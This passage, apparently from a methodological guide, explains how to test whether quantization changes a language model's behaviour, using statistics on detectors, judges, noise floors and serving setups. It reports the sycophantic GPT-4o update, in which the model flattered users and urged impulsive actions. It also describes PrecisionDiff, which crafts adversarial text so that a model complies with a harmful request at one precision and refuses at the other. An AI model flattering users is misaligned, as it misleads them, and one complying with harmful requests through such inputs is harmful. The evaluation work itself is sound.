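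Language is a plausible source of fragility because quantizers often calibrate on English text alone. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* used 128 English samples to calibrate a 4-bit model, and human raters found a much larger decline in that model than the benchmarks showed. The raters compared pairs of answers to 150 difficult prompts. In Japanese, they preferred the quantized model in 42% of comparisons instead of 50%, which is a 16% decline. That is about 63 wins instead of 75, a gap that chance alone would produce roughly one time in twenty. English fell by 7.4% on the same prompts, and on an easier set the raters slightly preferred the quantized model's Japanese. The average decline of 10.5% across the four non-English languages is stronger evidence of damage than the result for any one of them, but it does not establish that Japanese suffered more than English.

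In a 35-billion-parameter model quantized to four bits, automatic maths scores fell by 2.2% in English and by an average of 13.1% in five other languages. But in the 103-billion-parameter model, English scores fell slightly more than the others.

Calibration text can't be the whole explanation, because languages in non-Latin scripts also lost slightly more, 3.7% against 3.0%, in an 8-billion-parameter model whose quantizer used no calibration data. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) tested this directly by quantizing Llama 3.3 70B with calibration text in different languages. English text did not disproportionately lower scores in other languages, and text in those languages did not significantly raise them. The study had no human raters, so it could have missed a loss of naturalness.

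The coding agent's team should translate some of the prompts for each behaviour into the languages its customers use, and report those results separately. If the Japanese counts drop, recalibrating in Japanese is worth trying, but it may not help.

### Finding behaviours nobody listed

A list of behaviours built from requirements includes only those somebody thought of. Few people would have predicted that a quantized model would repeat the opening of an article and stop, as Ferrara's 2.79-bit Qwen build did. To find such changes, someone has to read the two builds' answers side by side.

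1. The team draws several hundred prompts from real use, runs both builds on them, and sets half of the prompts aside unread.
2. A person or a model reads pairs of answers from the other half, in random order and without labels, and proposes specific differences.
3. The team rewrites each proposal as a yes-or-no question about a single answer. "Seems lazier" might become "ends without running the tests".
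4. A detector counts each one on the prompts that nobody has read.

The last step is essential because anyone who looks for differences will find some. If a reader proposes 40 differences and none is real, about two will still pass a test at the usual 5% level, and far more will seem convincing on the pairs that inspired them. It also helps to include, without telling the reader, some pairs in which both answers come from the full-precision build. A reader who reports as many differences in those pairs as in the others is describing ordinary variation.

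The reader doesn't have to go through every pair, because a change that affects 2% of prompts has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 150 randomly chosen pairs. A model can read thousands, which helps with rarer changes, although its proposals tend to need more rewriting. Sorting pairs by difference in length or number of tool calls puts the most unusual ones first, but the reader should also look at some random pairs, since a missing warning may change only one sentence.

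Teams should also turn informal complaints into behaviours they can count. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy in its launch evaluations to weigh against the good results.

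This was a training update, not quantization, but a quantized build could get through release checks in the same way. The behaviour was also foreseeable, since OpenAI had told the model to avoid it in its published guidelines. A team can go through its written rules and check whether it counts the behaviour each one covers.

### Searching for disagreements

Reading pairs of responses finds differences that ordinary prompts reveal. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PrecisionDiff, a tool that searches for unusual prompts that reveal differences. It treats one model at two precisions as two programs that should behave the same way. It adds text to a harmful request and repeatedly changes that text, keeping the changes that bring the model closer to refusing at one precision and complying at the other.

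The search succeeded for 64% to 100% of requests, depending on the model and the pair of precisions. These rates are almost no help in estimating how often users will see a difference, because the tool picks inputs on which the two versions disagree, and customers may never type anything similar. Two builds that disagree on one ordinary prompt in a million could still score 100%, as long as the search can find such a prompt. The search even succeeded 84% of the time on average between BF16 and FP16, which most teams treat as interchangeable.

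The inputs are still useful. They prove that a disagreement is possible, which matters if attackers can choose their own prompts, and they may suggest a kind of request to sample more heavily. A team should keep them in a separate set and exclude them from any count it intends to interpret as a rate.

### A shortlist for the coding agent

Suppose the company's agent handles 100,000 tasks a month. For each behaviour, the team estimates how many tasks call for it, how much quantization might change the rate of that behaviour, and how many hours a user loses, on average, to one failure. All the numbers are invented.

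| Behaviour | Occasions | Assumed change (points) | Extra failures | Hours per failure | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before an irreversible command | 1,000 | 3 | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| Leaves off-limits files alone | 4,000 | 2 | 80 | 3 | 240 |
| Reports that tests failed | 10,000 | 2 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Runs harmless commands without asking | 90,000 | 3 | 2,700 | 0.05 | 135 |
| Replies in the user's language | 15,000 | 2 | 300 | 0.1 | 30 |

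The two behaviours that involve asking have the larger assumed change because the company trained them in itself, at the end of training, and because many decisions about whether to ask are close. The 20 hours for an unconfirmed command averages many commands that the user wanted anyway with a few that destroy weeks of work. If the true figure were five hours, the behaviour would drop to third place but stay on the list.

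The team shortlists the behaviours in the first four rows of the table. It leaves out replying in the user's language, but it translates a fifth of the prompts for the other behaviours into Japanese and will notice if the replies come back in English. The fifth behaviour on the shortlist is refusing to write malware. The team cannot use the table to rank it, because the victims are not the company's users, so it includes it as a matter of policy. Empty answers and answers that hit the length limit don't need a place on the shortlist, since a script can count them on every prompt in the set.

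Each behaviour also has an opposite error, and a build can pass an assertion by always making that error. An agent that asks for confirmation before every command would score perfectly on irreversible commands but interrupt users thousands of times a month, so needless confirmation has its own row. The team handles the other opposite errors through its choice of prompts.

| Behaviour | Opposite error | Prompts that reveal it |
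|---|---|---|
| Asks before an irreversible command | Asks when nothing is at stake | The same task with a folder that the agent can regenerate |
| Leaves off-limits files alone | Avoids files it should edit | Tasks that require a change in the neighbouring file |
| Reports that tests failed | Reports failures that did not happen | Tasks on which every test passes |
| Runs harmless commands without asking | Runs risky ones without asking | The irreversible commands in the first row |
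| Refuses to write malware | Refuses legitimate security work | Requests to fix a vulnerability or explain a past attack |

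## How can a behaviour be turned into a reliable count?

A reliable count starts with a definition that two people would apply in the same way. "The agent asks for confirmation before an irreversible command" is hard to apply consistently to real transcripts. A workable definition might require the agent to say what the command will do, ask the user to approve it, and end its turn without running it. The team should read a few dozen answers from the full-precision build and write down how to label the borderline cases.

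| What the agent does | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Announces the deletion, then runs it | Did not ask | The user had no chance to stop it |
| Asks, but runs the command in the same turn | Did not ask | Same reason |
| Asks which folder the user means, deletes that one | Did not ask | The user never approved a permanent loss |
| Gives the user the command to run themselves | Handed over | The agent ran nothing |
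| Moves the files to a recycle bin | Avoided | The user can undo it |

The last two cases have their own labels because they are neither confirmations nor failures. If quantization made the agent hand over more commands, a yes-or-no count would show fewer confirmations even though nothing dangerous had happened. Ferrara uses six labels for the same reason, to distinguish answers that assert a stereotype, answers that report it as other people's belief, and answers that go along with a loaded request without asserting anything. The judge must also quote, in at most 25 words, the passage that decided the label, which makes its decisions quick to check.

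The choice of unit, command or task, matters as much as the definition of the behaviour. A long task may involve ten irreversible commands. If the agent confirms each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it confirms all ten in 60% of tasks. If the rate per command falls to 94%, the rate per task falls by six points, so the same change is within a three-point margin when measured per command but outside it when measured per task. Counting tasks gives both builds the same denominator, whereas counting commands does not if one build gives up early and issues fewer of them.

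### Empty, echoed and unfinished answers

In the coding agent example, the full-precision build asked on 912 of 1,000 tasks and the target build on 884. Suppose the target build hit the length limit before reaching the command on 50 tasks, and the full-precision build had asked on 22 of those.

| Answers counted | Full-precision build asks | Target build asks | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
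| All 1,000 tasks | 912 of 1,000 (91.2%) | 884 of 1,000 (88.4%) | −2.8 |
| Each build's finished answers | 912 of 1,000 (91.2%) | 884 of 950 (93.1%) | +1.9 |
| The 950 tasks that both finished | 890 of 950 (93.7%) | 884 of 950 (93.1%) | −0.6 |

The middle row is misleading because it drops the unfinished tasks only from the target build's results. Even the full-precision build rarely asked for confirmation on those tasks, so dropping them makes the target build look better than the original. The other two rows are worth reporting. For users, the confirmation rate fell by 2.8 points, but most of that loss came from answers that never finished, and the team should look for the cause there before blaming the agent's judgement.

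A rate over all answers can also hide a change. In Ferrara's 2.27-bit Qwen build, endorsements of stereotypes rose by only 0.3 points over all answers, because more than half the answers repeated the article's opening. Among answers that continued the article, endorsements rose by 10.7 points. The risk is greatest for behaviours that a team wants to be rare, such as writing malware or asking needless questions, because a build that writes nothing would have a rate of zero.

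Whether an unfinished answer should count as a failure depends on the behaviour. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested compressed models on financial questions and marked every answer that reached 2,048 tokens as wrong. The original models reached that limit on under 4% of questions and the worst pruned build on about 45%. The researchers read these answers and found repetition and digressions, so a longer limit would probably not have helped.

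In other cases the token limit affects the result. With reasoning on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, Ferrara's 2.22-bit Gemma build had a slightly lower rate of stereotype endorsement than the 4.90-bit build, at 19.3% against 20.9%. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its rate was higher, at 20.4% against 16.1%. A test should therefore use the limit that users will have and report the share of answers that reach it.

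### Programs, patterns, judges and people

The best detector is a program that checks for the behaviour exactly, where one exists. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, checked code by extracting the longest code block, removing the tests the model had written and running hidden tests. For the coding agent, a program can determine from the log whether the command ran before the user replied, but it cannot easily determine whether the question made the danger clear.

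A program has to find the answer in a model's output before it can check it. Singh scored one unmodified model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, using two extraction rules that come with the same test software. On the same outputs, accuracy was 0.232 under the strict rule and 0.566 under the flexible one. The model often wrote its answer as "#### $18", and the strict rule rejected the dollar sign. It discarded 617 of 1,000 answers, 336 of which Singh's own extractor marked as correct. A quantized build that differed only in leaving out the dollar sign would have appeared much better at maths under the strict rule.

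Text patterns have the same weakness on a larger scale, because there are many ways to refuse or to ask permission. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal rates from a pattern matcher and a judge differed by as much as 65.45 points, for Mistral 7B in Q4_K_M. The judge's count barely moved from the baseline in that format, so much of the gap probably existed before quantization. Kadadekar flags any build on which the two detectors differ by 20 points or more, a safeguard that takes little effort.

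Judges handle new wording better, but they also make errors. Kadadekar had a second judge relabel 11,470 answers, and it agreed with the first on 89.9%. They disagreed mainly over harmful content accompanied by disclaimers, which a written definition could have settled. None of the ten builds with dangerous refusal losses changed category after the relabelling. However, this may offer limited reassurance, because the figures suggest that the categories depend on the pattern matcher's count, which a new judge cannot change.

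Raw agreement needs a correction for chance. If both judges say yes to 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

> kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kadadekar's judges had a kappa of 0.873. Two judges in the study by Ye and colleagues agreed slightly more often, on 91.6% of answers, but their kappa was only 0.76 because chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement.

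Agreement also varies greatly with the behaviour, and a definition that works for people may still be too subtle for an automated judge. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorted faulty reasoning into categories, on which two people agreed with a kappa of 0.906. Two automated judges agreed on 90.3% of the answers with no failure, but on only 7.7% of those with needless extra computation and none of those in which an early error spread unnoticed.

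| Labels compared | Behaviour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar: two judges | Unbiased multiple-choice answers | 98.0% |
| Kadadekar: two judges | Refusing harmful requests | 91.1% |
| Kadadekar: two judges | Truthful answers | 73.8% |
| Ye and colleagues: main judge and a person | Correct financial answers | 91.4% |
| Ferrara: main judge and a person | Endorsing a stereotype | 87.0% |
| Ferrara: main judge and a person | Rebutting a stereotype | 69.0% |
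| *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*: two judges | Types of faulty reasoning | 71.3% |

The figure for rebuttals comes from 80 answers that one annotator labelled. Ferrara's main judge flagged 98% of the answers the annotator labelled as rebuttals (recall 0.98), but only 61% of the answers it flagged had that label (precision 0.61). The judge's rebuttal rate was therefore 76%, compared with the annotator's 47%.

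### When do a detector's errors cancel?

A detector that is wrong about the rate can still be right about the change. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of answers with the behaviour that it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of answers without the behaviour that it flags anyway. Adding the correct and incorrect flags gives

> observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

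If both numbers are the same for both builds, subtracting one observed rate from the other leaves

> observed change = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true change

The errors then shrink the measured change, but they cannot create one, and they cannot reverse it if the detector is better than guessing. This no longer holds if quantization alters the style of the answers and the detector handles the new style differently. In each row below, the full-precision build truly asks on 91.2% of tasks. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% on that build's answers, so the observed rate is 82.5%.

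| Detector on the target build | True rate, target | Observed rate, target | True change (points) | Observed change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors | 88.4% | 80.1% | −2.8 | −2.4 |
| Sensitivity falls to 80% | 91.2% | 73.4% | 0 | −9.1 |
| False-positive rate rises to 50% | 81.2% | 82.5% | −10.0 | 0.0 |

In the second row, the target build might have switched from "Shall I proceed?" to "Let me know when you're ready", which the detector often misses. The gate would then block a build that still asked for confirmation as often as before. In the third row, the target build might often announce a command with a rhetorical question and then run it. If the detector counted those questions as confirmations, the gate would pass a build whose confirmation rate had fallen by ten points.

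Detector errors distort churn more than net change, because they add to churn even when they are equally common in both builds. If two builds asked on exactly the same 912 of the 1,000 tasks, a detector with the error rates above would still report different results on about 17% of the tasks, assuming that it erred independently on each answer.

Ferrara's sample cannot show whether the judge's errors cancelled out, because it contains no full-precision answers and only about 16 from each quantized build. The published figures imply that the judge labelled 56% of non-rebuttals as rebuttals. If that rate held for every build, Bonsai's measured fall from 85.6% to 57.2% would mean that its true rebuttal rate fell from about 70% to about 2%. But the annotator found four rebuttals among 16 Bonsai answers, so either the judge's error rates differ between builds or the estimate is too rough. When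 Ferrara counted only answers that both judges called rebuttals, the losses in the four most compressed builds remained, although the loss in the 2.22-bit Gemma build shrank from 27.6 points to 12.5.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case where a judge's errors reversed a result. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but a judge that read their reasoning scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Two precisions of one model should differ less in style than two separate models, though a build that rambles or repeats itself may be an exception.

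The formula can also be turned round to estimate the true rate:

> true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both describe this correction, which dates from 1978, using error rates estimated from human-labelled answers. The team has to estimate these rates separately for each build. When Fiedler applied the rates from Qwen's answers to both models, the correction put Gemma 33 points behind.

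The correction is rarely precise enough to settle a close result. With 100 true confirmations labelled per build, an estimated sensitivity of 90% is uncertain by about 6 points, and the difference in sensitivity between two builds is uncertain by about 8 points. The correction also fails when a detector finds almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents that carry out transactions, and concludes that even a reported failure rate of zero is little evidence of the true rate.

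A judge can also change between batches of answers. Ferrara had the Gemini judge relabel 150 answers a day later, and it removed 24 of its 75 endorsement labels and added none. The likely cause was an automatic update to the program that sent the requests. Ferrara later regenerated one 4-bit build's answers and had them judged again. Endorsements appeared to have fallen by 7.0 points when the Gemini judge's new labels were compared with its baseline labels from before Ferrara stopped the updates, but the other judge's labels showed almost no change.

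Fixing the judge's name is not enough to prevent this. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a judge reached through a service like OpenRouter may run at different precisions from one request to the next. It recommends also fixing the host and recording which host answered each request. The team should also mix both builds' answers in one batch so that any remaining drift affects both builds equally.

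### Checking labels by hand

People should label answers without knowing which build wrote them or what the detector decided. Ye and colleagues limited this work by having one author label all 252 answers on which the two judges disagreed and a random 252 on which they agreed. That author sided with the main judge in about three fifths of the disagreements. Disagreements made up half of the labelled sample but only 8.4% of all answers, so the researchers weighted each group by its true share. Without the weights, the main judge's measured agreement with the author would have been roughly 77% instead of 91.4%.

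A release gate can use the same design, with disagreements between builds instead of between judges. In the coding agent example, the detector found 52 lost confirmations and 24 gained. Suppose people read all 76 pairs of answers and find that in 20 of the losses and 4 of the gains, the builds behaved alike and the detector misjudged one of the two answers. That leaves 32 losses and 20 gains, and the net change shrinks from −2.8 points to −1.2.

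Reading only the disagreements would favour the target build, because it can remove changes from the count but never add any. The team should also read a random sample of the 924 pairs on which the detector saw no difference. If 2 of 100 are losses it missed, that suggests about 18 among the 924, and the net change returns to −3.0 points. An estimate based on two cases is imprecise, so the team would want to read more pairs before deciding.

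Kaplan describes a check on the whole procedure. The unmodified model answers each prompt twice, and the judge rates both answers without being told their source. However biased the judge is, the expected difference is zero, so a large difference means something in the procedure is wrong. Over 220 prompts, the measured difference was −0.05 on a seven-point scale, well within the noise. Because both answers come from the original model, this check cannot reveal a detector that performs poorly on the target build's new style. Detecting that problem requires people to label answers from each build.

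### One answer per prompt or several?

Always taking the top-scoring token gives one nearly repeatable answer per prompt, which makes the two builds easy to compare. But it reduces each prompt to yes or no. Where a single token decides whether the agent asks, a small shift can flip the answer if the probabilities are nearly tied, while a fall in the probability of asking from 95% to 60% doesn't change it. Users whose software samples from the probabilities would notice that fall far more than the small shift.

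Sampling once per prompt can also make identical builds look different. At a temperature of 0.7, a common setting for random sampling, Kaplan's unmodified model got the same result twice on only 31 of 40 hard problems, so two identical builds would have shown churn of about 22%. With several samples per prompt, the team can estimate how often the agent asks on each task and average these rates. Ferrara's five answers to a prompt do not count as five independent prompts, which affects how intervals are calculated.

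The team should keep the average rather than count prompts on which the behaviour appears at least once, because that count depends heavily on the number of samples. For example, a behaviour with a 10% chance per answer appears at least once in five samples 41% of the time. If users will get sampled answers, the gate should use their sampling settings, and the single top-scoring answer is best kept for tracing individual failures.

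### Fixing the rules in advance

The team should settle the prompts, definition of the behaviour, detector, length limit and treatment of unusable answers before it sees any results from the target build. Otherwise the team can easily decide that an awkward prompt was unfair. Singh froze the protocol before the main experiment and allowed an item to be excluded only if the test software failed on it for every method compared. Kaplan wrote predictions for every condition into the analysis script before generating any answers.

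Choosing prompts by the baseline's results also biases the comparison, as it did in the maths test of GLM 5.2. If the company kept only the tasks on which the full-precision agent had asked in a trial run, and reused that run as the baseline, the agent would have asked on every task in the baseline. Even a second run of the same agent could then only match that result or do worse.

Some problems with a scoring rule appear only after the test has started, as the repeated openings did in Ferrara's study. If the team has saved every answer, it can correct the rule and rescore both builds without running either model again. It should record the change and the results under both rules. If the new rule turns a fail into a pass, the team should confirm the result on unused prompts.

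## How can the effect of precision be separated from other differences?

A team that compares a quantized build with its original usually changes more than the precision. It may run the original with vLLM on a server and the quantized file with llama.cpp on a laptop, and any effect of those differences will then look like damage from quantization. The team must hold everything else fixed to find out whether precision caused a change. A test of whether users will get a different agent must instead use the setup they will have, including any other differences from the original.

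One extra run is enough to answer both questions. In the coding agent example, suppose the full-precision agent's 912 confirmations came from the company's current server, and the company also runs the 16-bit model in the software that will serve the 4-bit file.

| Weights | Serving setup | Tasks on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | Current | 912 of 1,000 |
| 16-bit | New | 896 of 1,000 |
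| 4-bit | New | 884 of 1,000 |

The release loses 2.8 points overall, 1.6 from the new setup and 1.2 from the 4-bit file. Net changes add up across the two steps, but churn does not, because a task can change at one step and change back at the next. The gate should compare the first row with the last, because that is the change users will notice. The middle row shows where to look for a remedy, since better rounding cannot recover the 1.6 points lost to the new setup.

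### What has to match

| Setting | What can go wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Origin of the weights | The quantizer may have started from an older or fine-tuned copy |
| Chat template and system prompt | The model may continue the conversation instead of replying, as Kimi did in vLLM |
| Sampling settings | Each engine fills in its own defaults for anything the request omits |
| Reasoning mode and token limit | One build may run out of tokens before it answers |
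| Engine and version | The same weights go through different routines |
| Hardware | The type and number of graphics cards affect the arithmetic |
| Batching | An answer can depend on which requests the server processes together |
| Cache | The server may round stored results, or reuse them from earlier requests |

The safest way to check the prompt is to compare the exact text that reaches the model. Singh did this for published results, using a hash (a short fingerprint) of each full prompt. In some pairs, the original and quantized models had no questions in common, although a leaderboard listed scores for both.

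Reasoning settings can make a test unusable. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) asked Kimi K2.6 to guess the date of unlabelled economic figures. The provider did not let users turn off the model's reasoning, and on 256 of 258 dates the model used up 16,384 tokens without answering.

The choice of engine can affect results more than most quantization does. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, changed only the engine, keeping the 16-bit weights, prompts and hardware fixed. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 solved 78.5% of school-level maths problems in the transformers library, 78.2% in llama.cpp and 61.9% in Ollama. Ollama is based on llama.cpp, so its lower score is more likely due to different defaults than to different arithmetic. The same model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 points between engines. Gaps this large are a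 good reason to distrust any comparison that runs some builds in Ollama and others elsewhere, as Kadadekar's does.

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian et al., 2026) attributes about 39% of the variation in scores under default settings to the inference engine. The rest comes from random sampling and differing default settings, both of which a team can control.

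An engine can also degrade one model's output without affecting another's. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. In the software they used to inspect activations, Llama 3.1 8B fell into repetition loops in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% in their main engine with identical weights. Qwen2.5 7B did not have this problem.

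### Why can answers differ at temperature zero?

At temperature zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, so identical requests ought to produce identical answers. They sometimes don't, because a computer rounds after every addition and the total then depends on the order. With three significant figures, for example:

> (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100
>
> 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

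In the first line, each 0.4 is too small to change the total by itself. In the second, the two 0.4s are added together before rounding can remove them.

A graphics card splits a long sum into parts, adds them in parallel and combines the results. The split affects rounding, and it depends on the card, on the routine (called a kernel) that the engine selects, and sometimes on how many requests the server is handling. The resulting differences in scores are harmless unless two tokens are nearly tied, but they are not always tiny. According to *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), BF16 scores near the size of typical answer logits can only move in steps of 0.125. In its tests, processing eight questions together instead of one at a time shifted the scores by a median of 0.25 and changed five or six of 225 answers. Repeating the same batch for 11 of the questions gave identical scores.

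The arithmetic is repeatable as long as the order of additions stays the same. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) found that vLLM reproduced its results exactly when it reused the same kernels. In the paper's tests, batch size made almost no difference once the kernels were fixed, so its importance seems to vary with the software. vLLM also has a mode that fixes the order of additions whatever the load. Testing in this mode covers the released system only if that system also uses it, and with 32 simultaneous requests the mode ran at 0.55 times the normal speed.

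### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the number of prompts on which the full-precision build behaves differently between two runs under the same serving conditions. The team measures it by running every prompt twice and restarting the server between runs.

When Kübler and colleagues reran their unmodified Llama 3.1 8B with the same command, 1.31% of answers flipped. Three changes that in theory should have no effect flipped more. Using one graphics card instead of eight flipped 2.40%, an older type of card 2.73%, and a different engine 2.76%. Overall accuracy moved by at most 0.14 points, and their tests flagged none of these runs as worse. But on one of the smaller benchmarks, the run on the older card scored 0.53 points higher, so a strict limit on each benchmark could raise a false alarm.

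Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, compared such changes with quantization on the same 2,400 questions. They used two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, that choose from a fixed list of options. NVFP4 in the table is NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format.

| What changed | Decisions changed, 9B | Decisions changed, 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
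| Restart, vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Engine, transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 16-bit to Q8_0, llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| 16-bit to FP8, vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit to Q4_K_M, llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| 16-bit to NVFP4, vLLM | 139 | 136 |

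Every 4-bit build changed far more decisions than any restart or change of software. The 8-bit results depend more on choosing the right baseline. Q8_0 changed 21 of the 9B model's decisions, and these changes are a real effect of the 8-bit build because Q8_0 ran in llama.cpp, where restarts changed nothing. Compared with the 20 decisions that changed when an NVFP4 server restarted, they would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a restart.

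The kernel row is an example of something a team can easily change without knowing it. The version of transformers in this study selected a kernel based on which packages were installed, and it did not report which kernel it used.

One repeat may not be enough. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started a third NVFP4 server for the 27B model, pairs of servers differed on 4 to 22 decisions. The quantized build can also be much noisier than the original, so the team should repeat the runs for both.

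With both repeats, the team can work out how much of the churn between builds is real. Suppose that on a given prompt the full-precision build asks for confirmation with probability p and the target build with probability q. Two independent runs then differ with these probabilities:

> full-precision build against itself: 2p(1 − p)
>
> target build against itself: 2q(1 − q)
>
> one build against the other: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

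Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (p − q)², so over all prompts

> churn between builds − average churn of the two repeats = average of (p − q)²

In the coding agent example, churn between the builds was 7.6%. If repeat runs of the full-precision agent differ on 5% of tasks, and repeat runs of the 4-bit agent differ on 6%, subtracting the average of 5.5% leaves 2.1%. That could mean a shift of about 14 points in the chance of asking on every task (0.14² is about 0.02), or a complete reversal on 21 of the 1,000 tasks. If each agent's repeat runs differed on 7.6% of tasks, there would be no sign that the 4-bit file had changed the agent's decision on any task.

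Random sampling considerably increases how much results differ even when precision is unchanged. In Ferrara's tests, which sampled five answers per prompt, Qwen builds gained or lost all their endorsements of a stereotype between 8 and 4 bits on 9 to 13% of the requests for advice, stories and posts. Sampling alone would produce about as many changes.

### Cached prompts

An agent sends its whole conversation back to the server at every step. To save time, most servers use prefix caching, which keeps the key-value cache for the part they have already processed. Caching is not meant to affect the output, but reading stored results and recomputing them can involve adding numbers in different orders.

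Patodiya (2026) measured the effect of prefix caching on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks in *Same Request, Different Answer*, always taking the top-scoring token and sending one request at a time. Without prefix caching, repeated runs were identical in all ten configurations, down to the probability of each token. Turning prefix caching on changed the agent's trajectory (the text and actions it produced) on 36.2% of tasks for a 16-bit Qwen2.5 7B in llama.cpp and on 75.0% for the Q4_K_M build. The figures were 37.4% and 82.5% when averaged over ten random task orders with another of llama.cpp's caches turned off.

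These percentages count any difference in the text, however trivial. On single maths problems, caching changed the wording of 45.4% of the 4-bit model's answers, but changed whether the answer was correct in only 12 of 500 cases. Across all the maths runs, only the cached answer was correct in 13 cases and only the uncached answer in 7, which is consistent with caching having no effect on accuracy. Patodiya's tool-use tasks were too hard for these models, so the results don't show whether caching affected success.

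Patodiya also expanded the 4-bit weights into a 16-bit file and ran it with the 16-bit routines. Caching then changed 33.4% of trajectories, compared with 81.9% for the ordinary 4-bit build on the same task orders. Most of the extra sensitivity therefore came from the routines that llama.cpp uses for quantized weights, which also round activations to eight bits. A release team can use the same test to diagnose a lost behaviour. If the behaviour returns when the expanded file runs with 16-bit routines, the stored weights are probably not the cause, and a different engine may solve the problem.

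The other cache stores whole conversations and is on by default in llama.cpp. Repeating the same 80 tasks gave different results on 31 of them with this cache on, and on one with it off. Turning it off increased the average response time by only 5%. *Attention to Detail* (2026) found that prefix caching and the choice of attention kernel also measurably changed benchmark accuracy in vLLM, although neither is supposed to affect the output.

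To isolate the effect of precision, a team should turn off prefix caching for both builds. To test the system as shipped, the team should use the same caching settings users will have and run the tasks in several orders, because the contents of the cache depend on what the server handled before.

### What counts as full precision?

The 16-bit model that most studies treat as the original is itself less precise than a 32-bit one. Aamir and Bin Adil ran one model at 32 bits and in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, and compared the labels a judge gave each conversation. They had required 95% agreement with the 32-bit run. BF16 reached 88.4% and FP16 89.6%, so they ran the whole study at 32 bits. Some of the disagreement may come from the judge, which could label two similar answers differently. Even so, a behavioural difference of a few points between two builds could depend on the arithmetic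 format, which most reports omit.

Jia's results show that which build passes can depend on the choice of reference. The study compared how much revealing the date increased Qwen3.6-27B's pessimism about months of economic crisis with how much it did so for calm months. A larger increase for crisis months is a sign that the model was using its knowledge of what came next.

| Build | Effect of revealing the date (points) | 95% interval |
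|---|---|---|
| FP8 (reference) | 19.3 | 10.8 to 28.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 17.2 | 6.6 to 28.0 |
| BF16 | 5.6 | −2.3 to 13.4 |

Jia counted two builds as agreeing only if each build's estimate lay inside the other's interval. By this rule, the 4-bit build agreed with the FP8 reference, but the 16-bit (BF16) build did not. If BF16 had been the reference, as it was in Ferrara's study of the same model, both the FP8 and 4-bit builds would have failed.

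This is weak evidence that the 16-bit model really behaves differently, because the FP8 and BF16 intervals overlap, the two BF16 runs differed noticeably from each other, and two other measures agreed across all three builds. A team could easily get a result like this, so it should choose its reference before it sees the counts.

The file the quantizer started from is the reference for judging whether quantization caused a change in behaviour. The release decision instead uses the version whose behaviour the team has already tested and accepted. The two are usually the same, but choosing the reference takes more thought for some models.

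| Model | Sensible reference |
|---|---|
| Released in 16 bits, then quantized | The 16-bit release |
| Released in 4 bits, then converted to another format | The 4-bit release |
| Released in FP8, then fine-tuned in 16 bits | The fine-tuned 16-bit version |
| Retrained to work at one bit, such as Bonsai | None that isolates precision |

gpt-oss is an example of the second row because OpenAI released it with most of its weights in a 4-bit format. Expanding those weights to 16 bits produces a larger file with the same values, so it cannot recover a more precise original. In the last row, retraining changed even the parts of Bonsai that stayed at full precision. Comparing Bonsai with Qwen3.6-27B can therefore show whether users would notice a difference, but not how much of it is due to the bit width.

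The reference should also stay the same from one release to the next. If each build is compared only with the previous one, three successive builds can each lose two points, stay within a three-point margin, and together lose six points.

### Why test the exact file?

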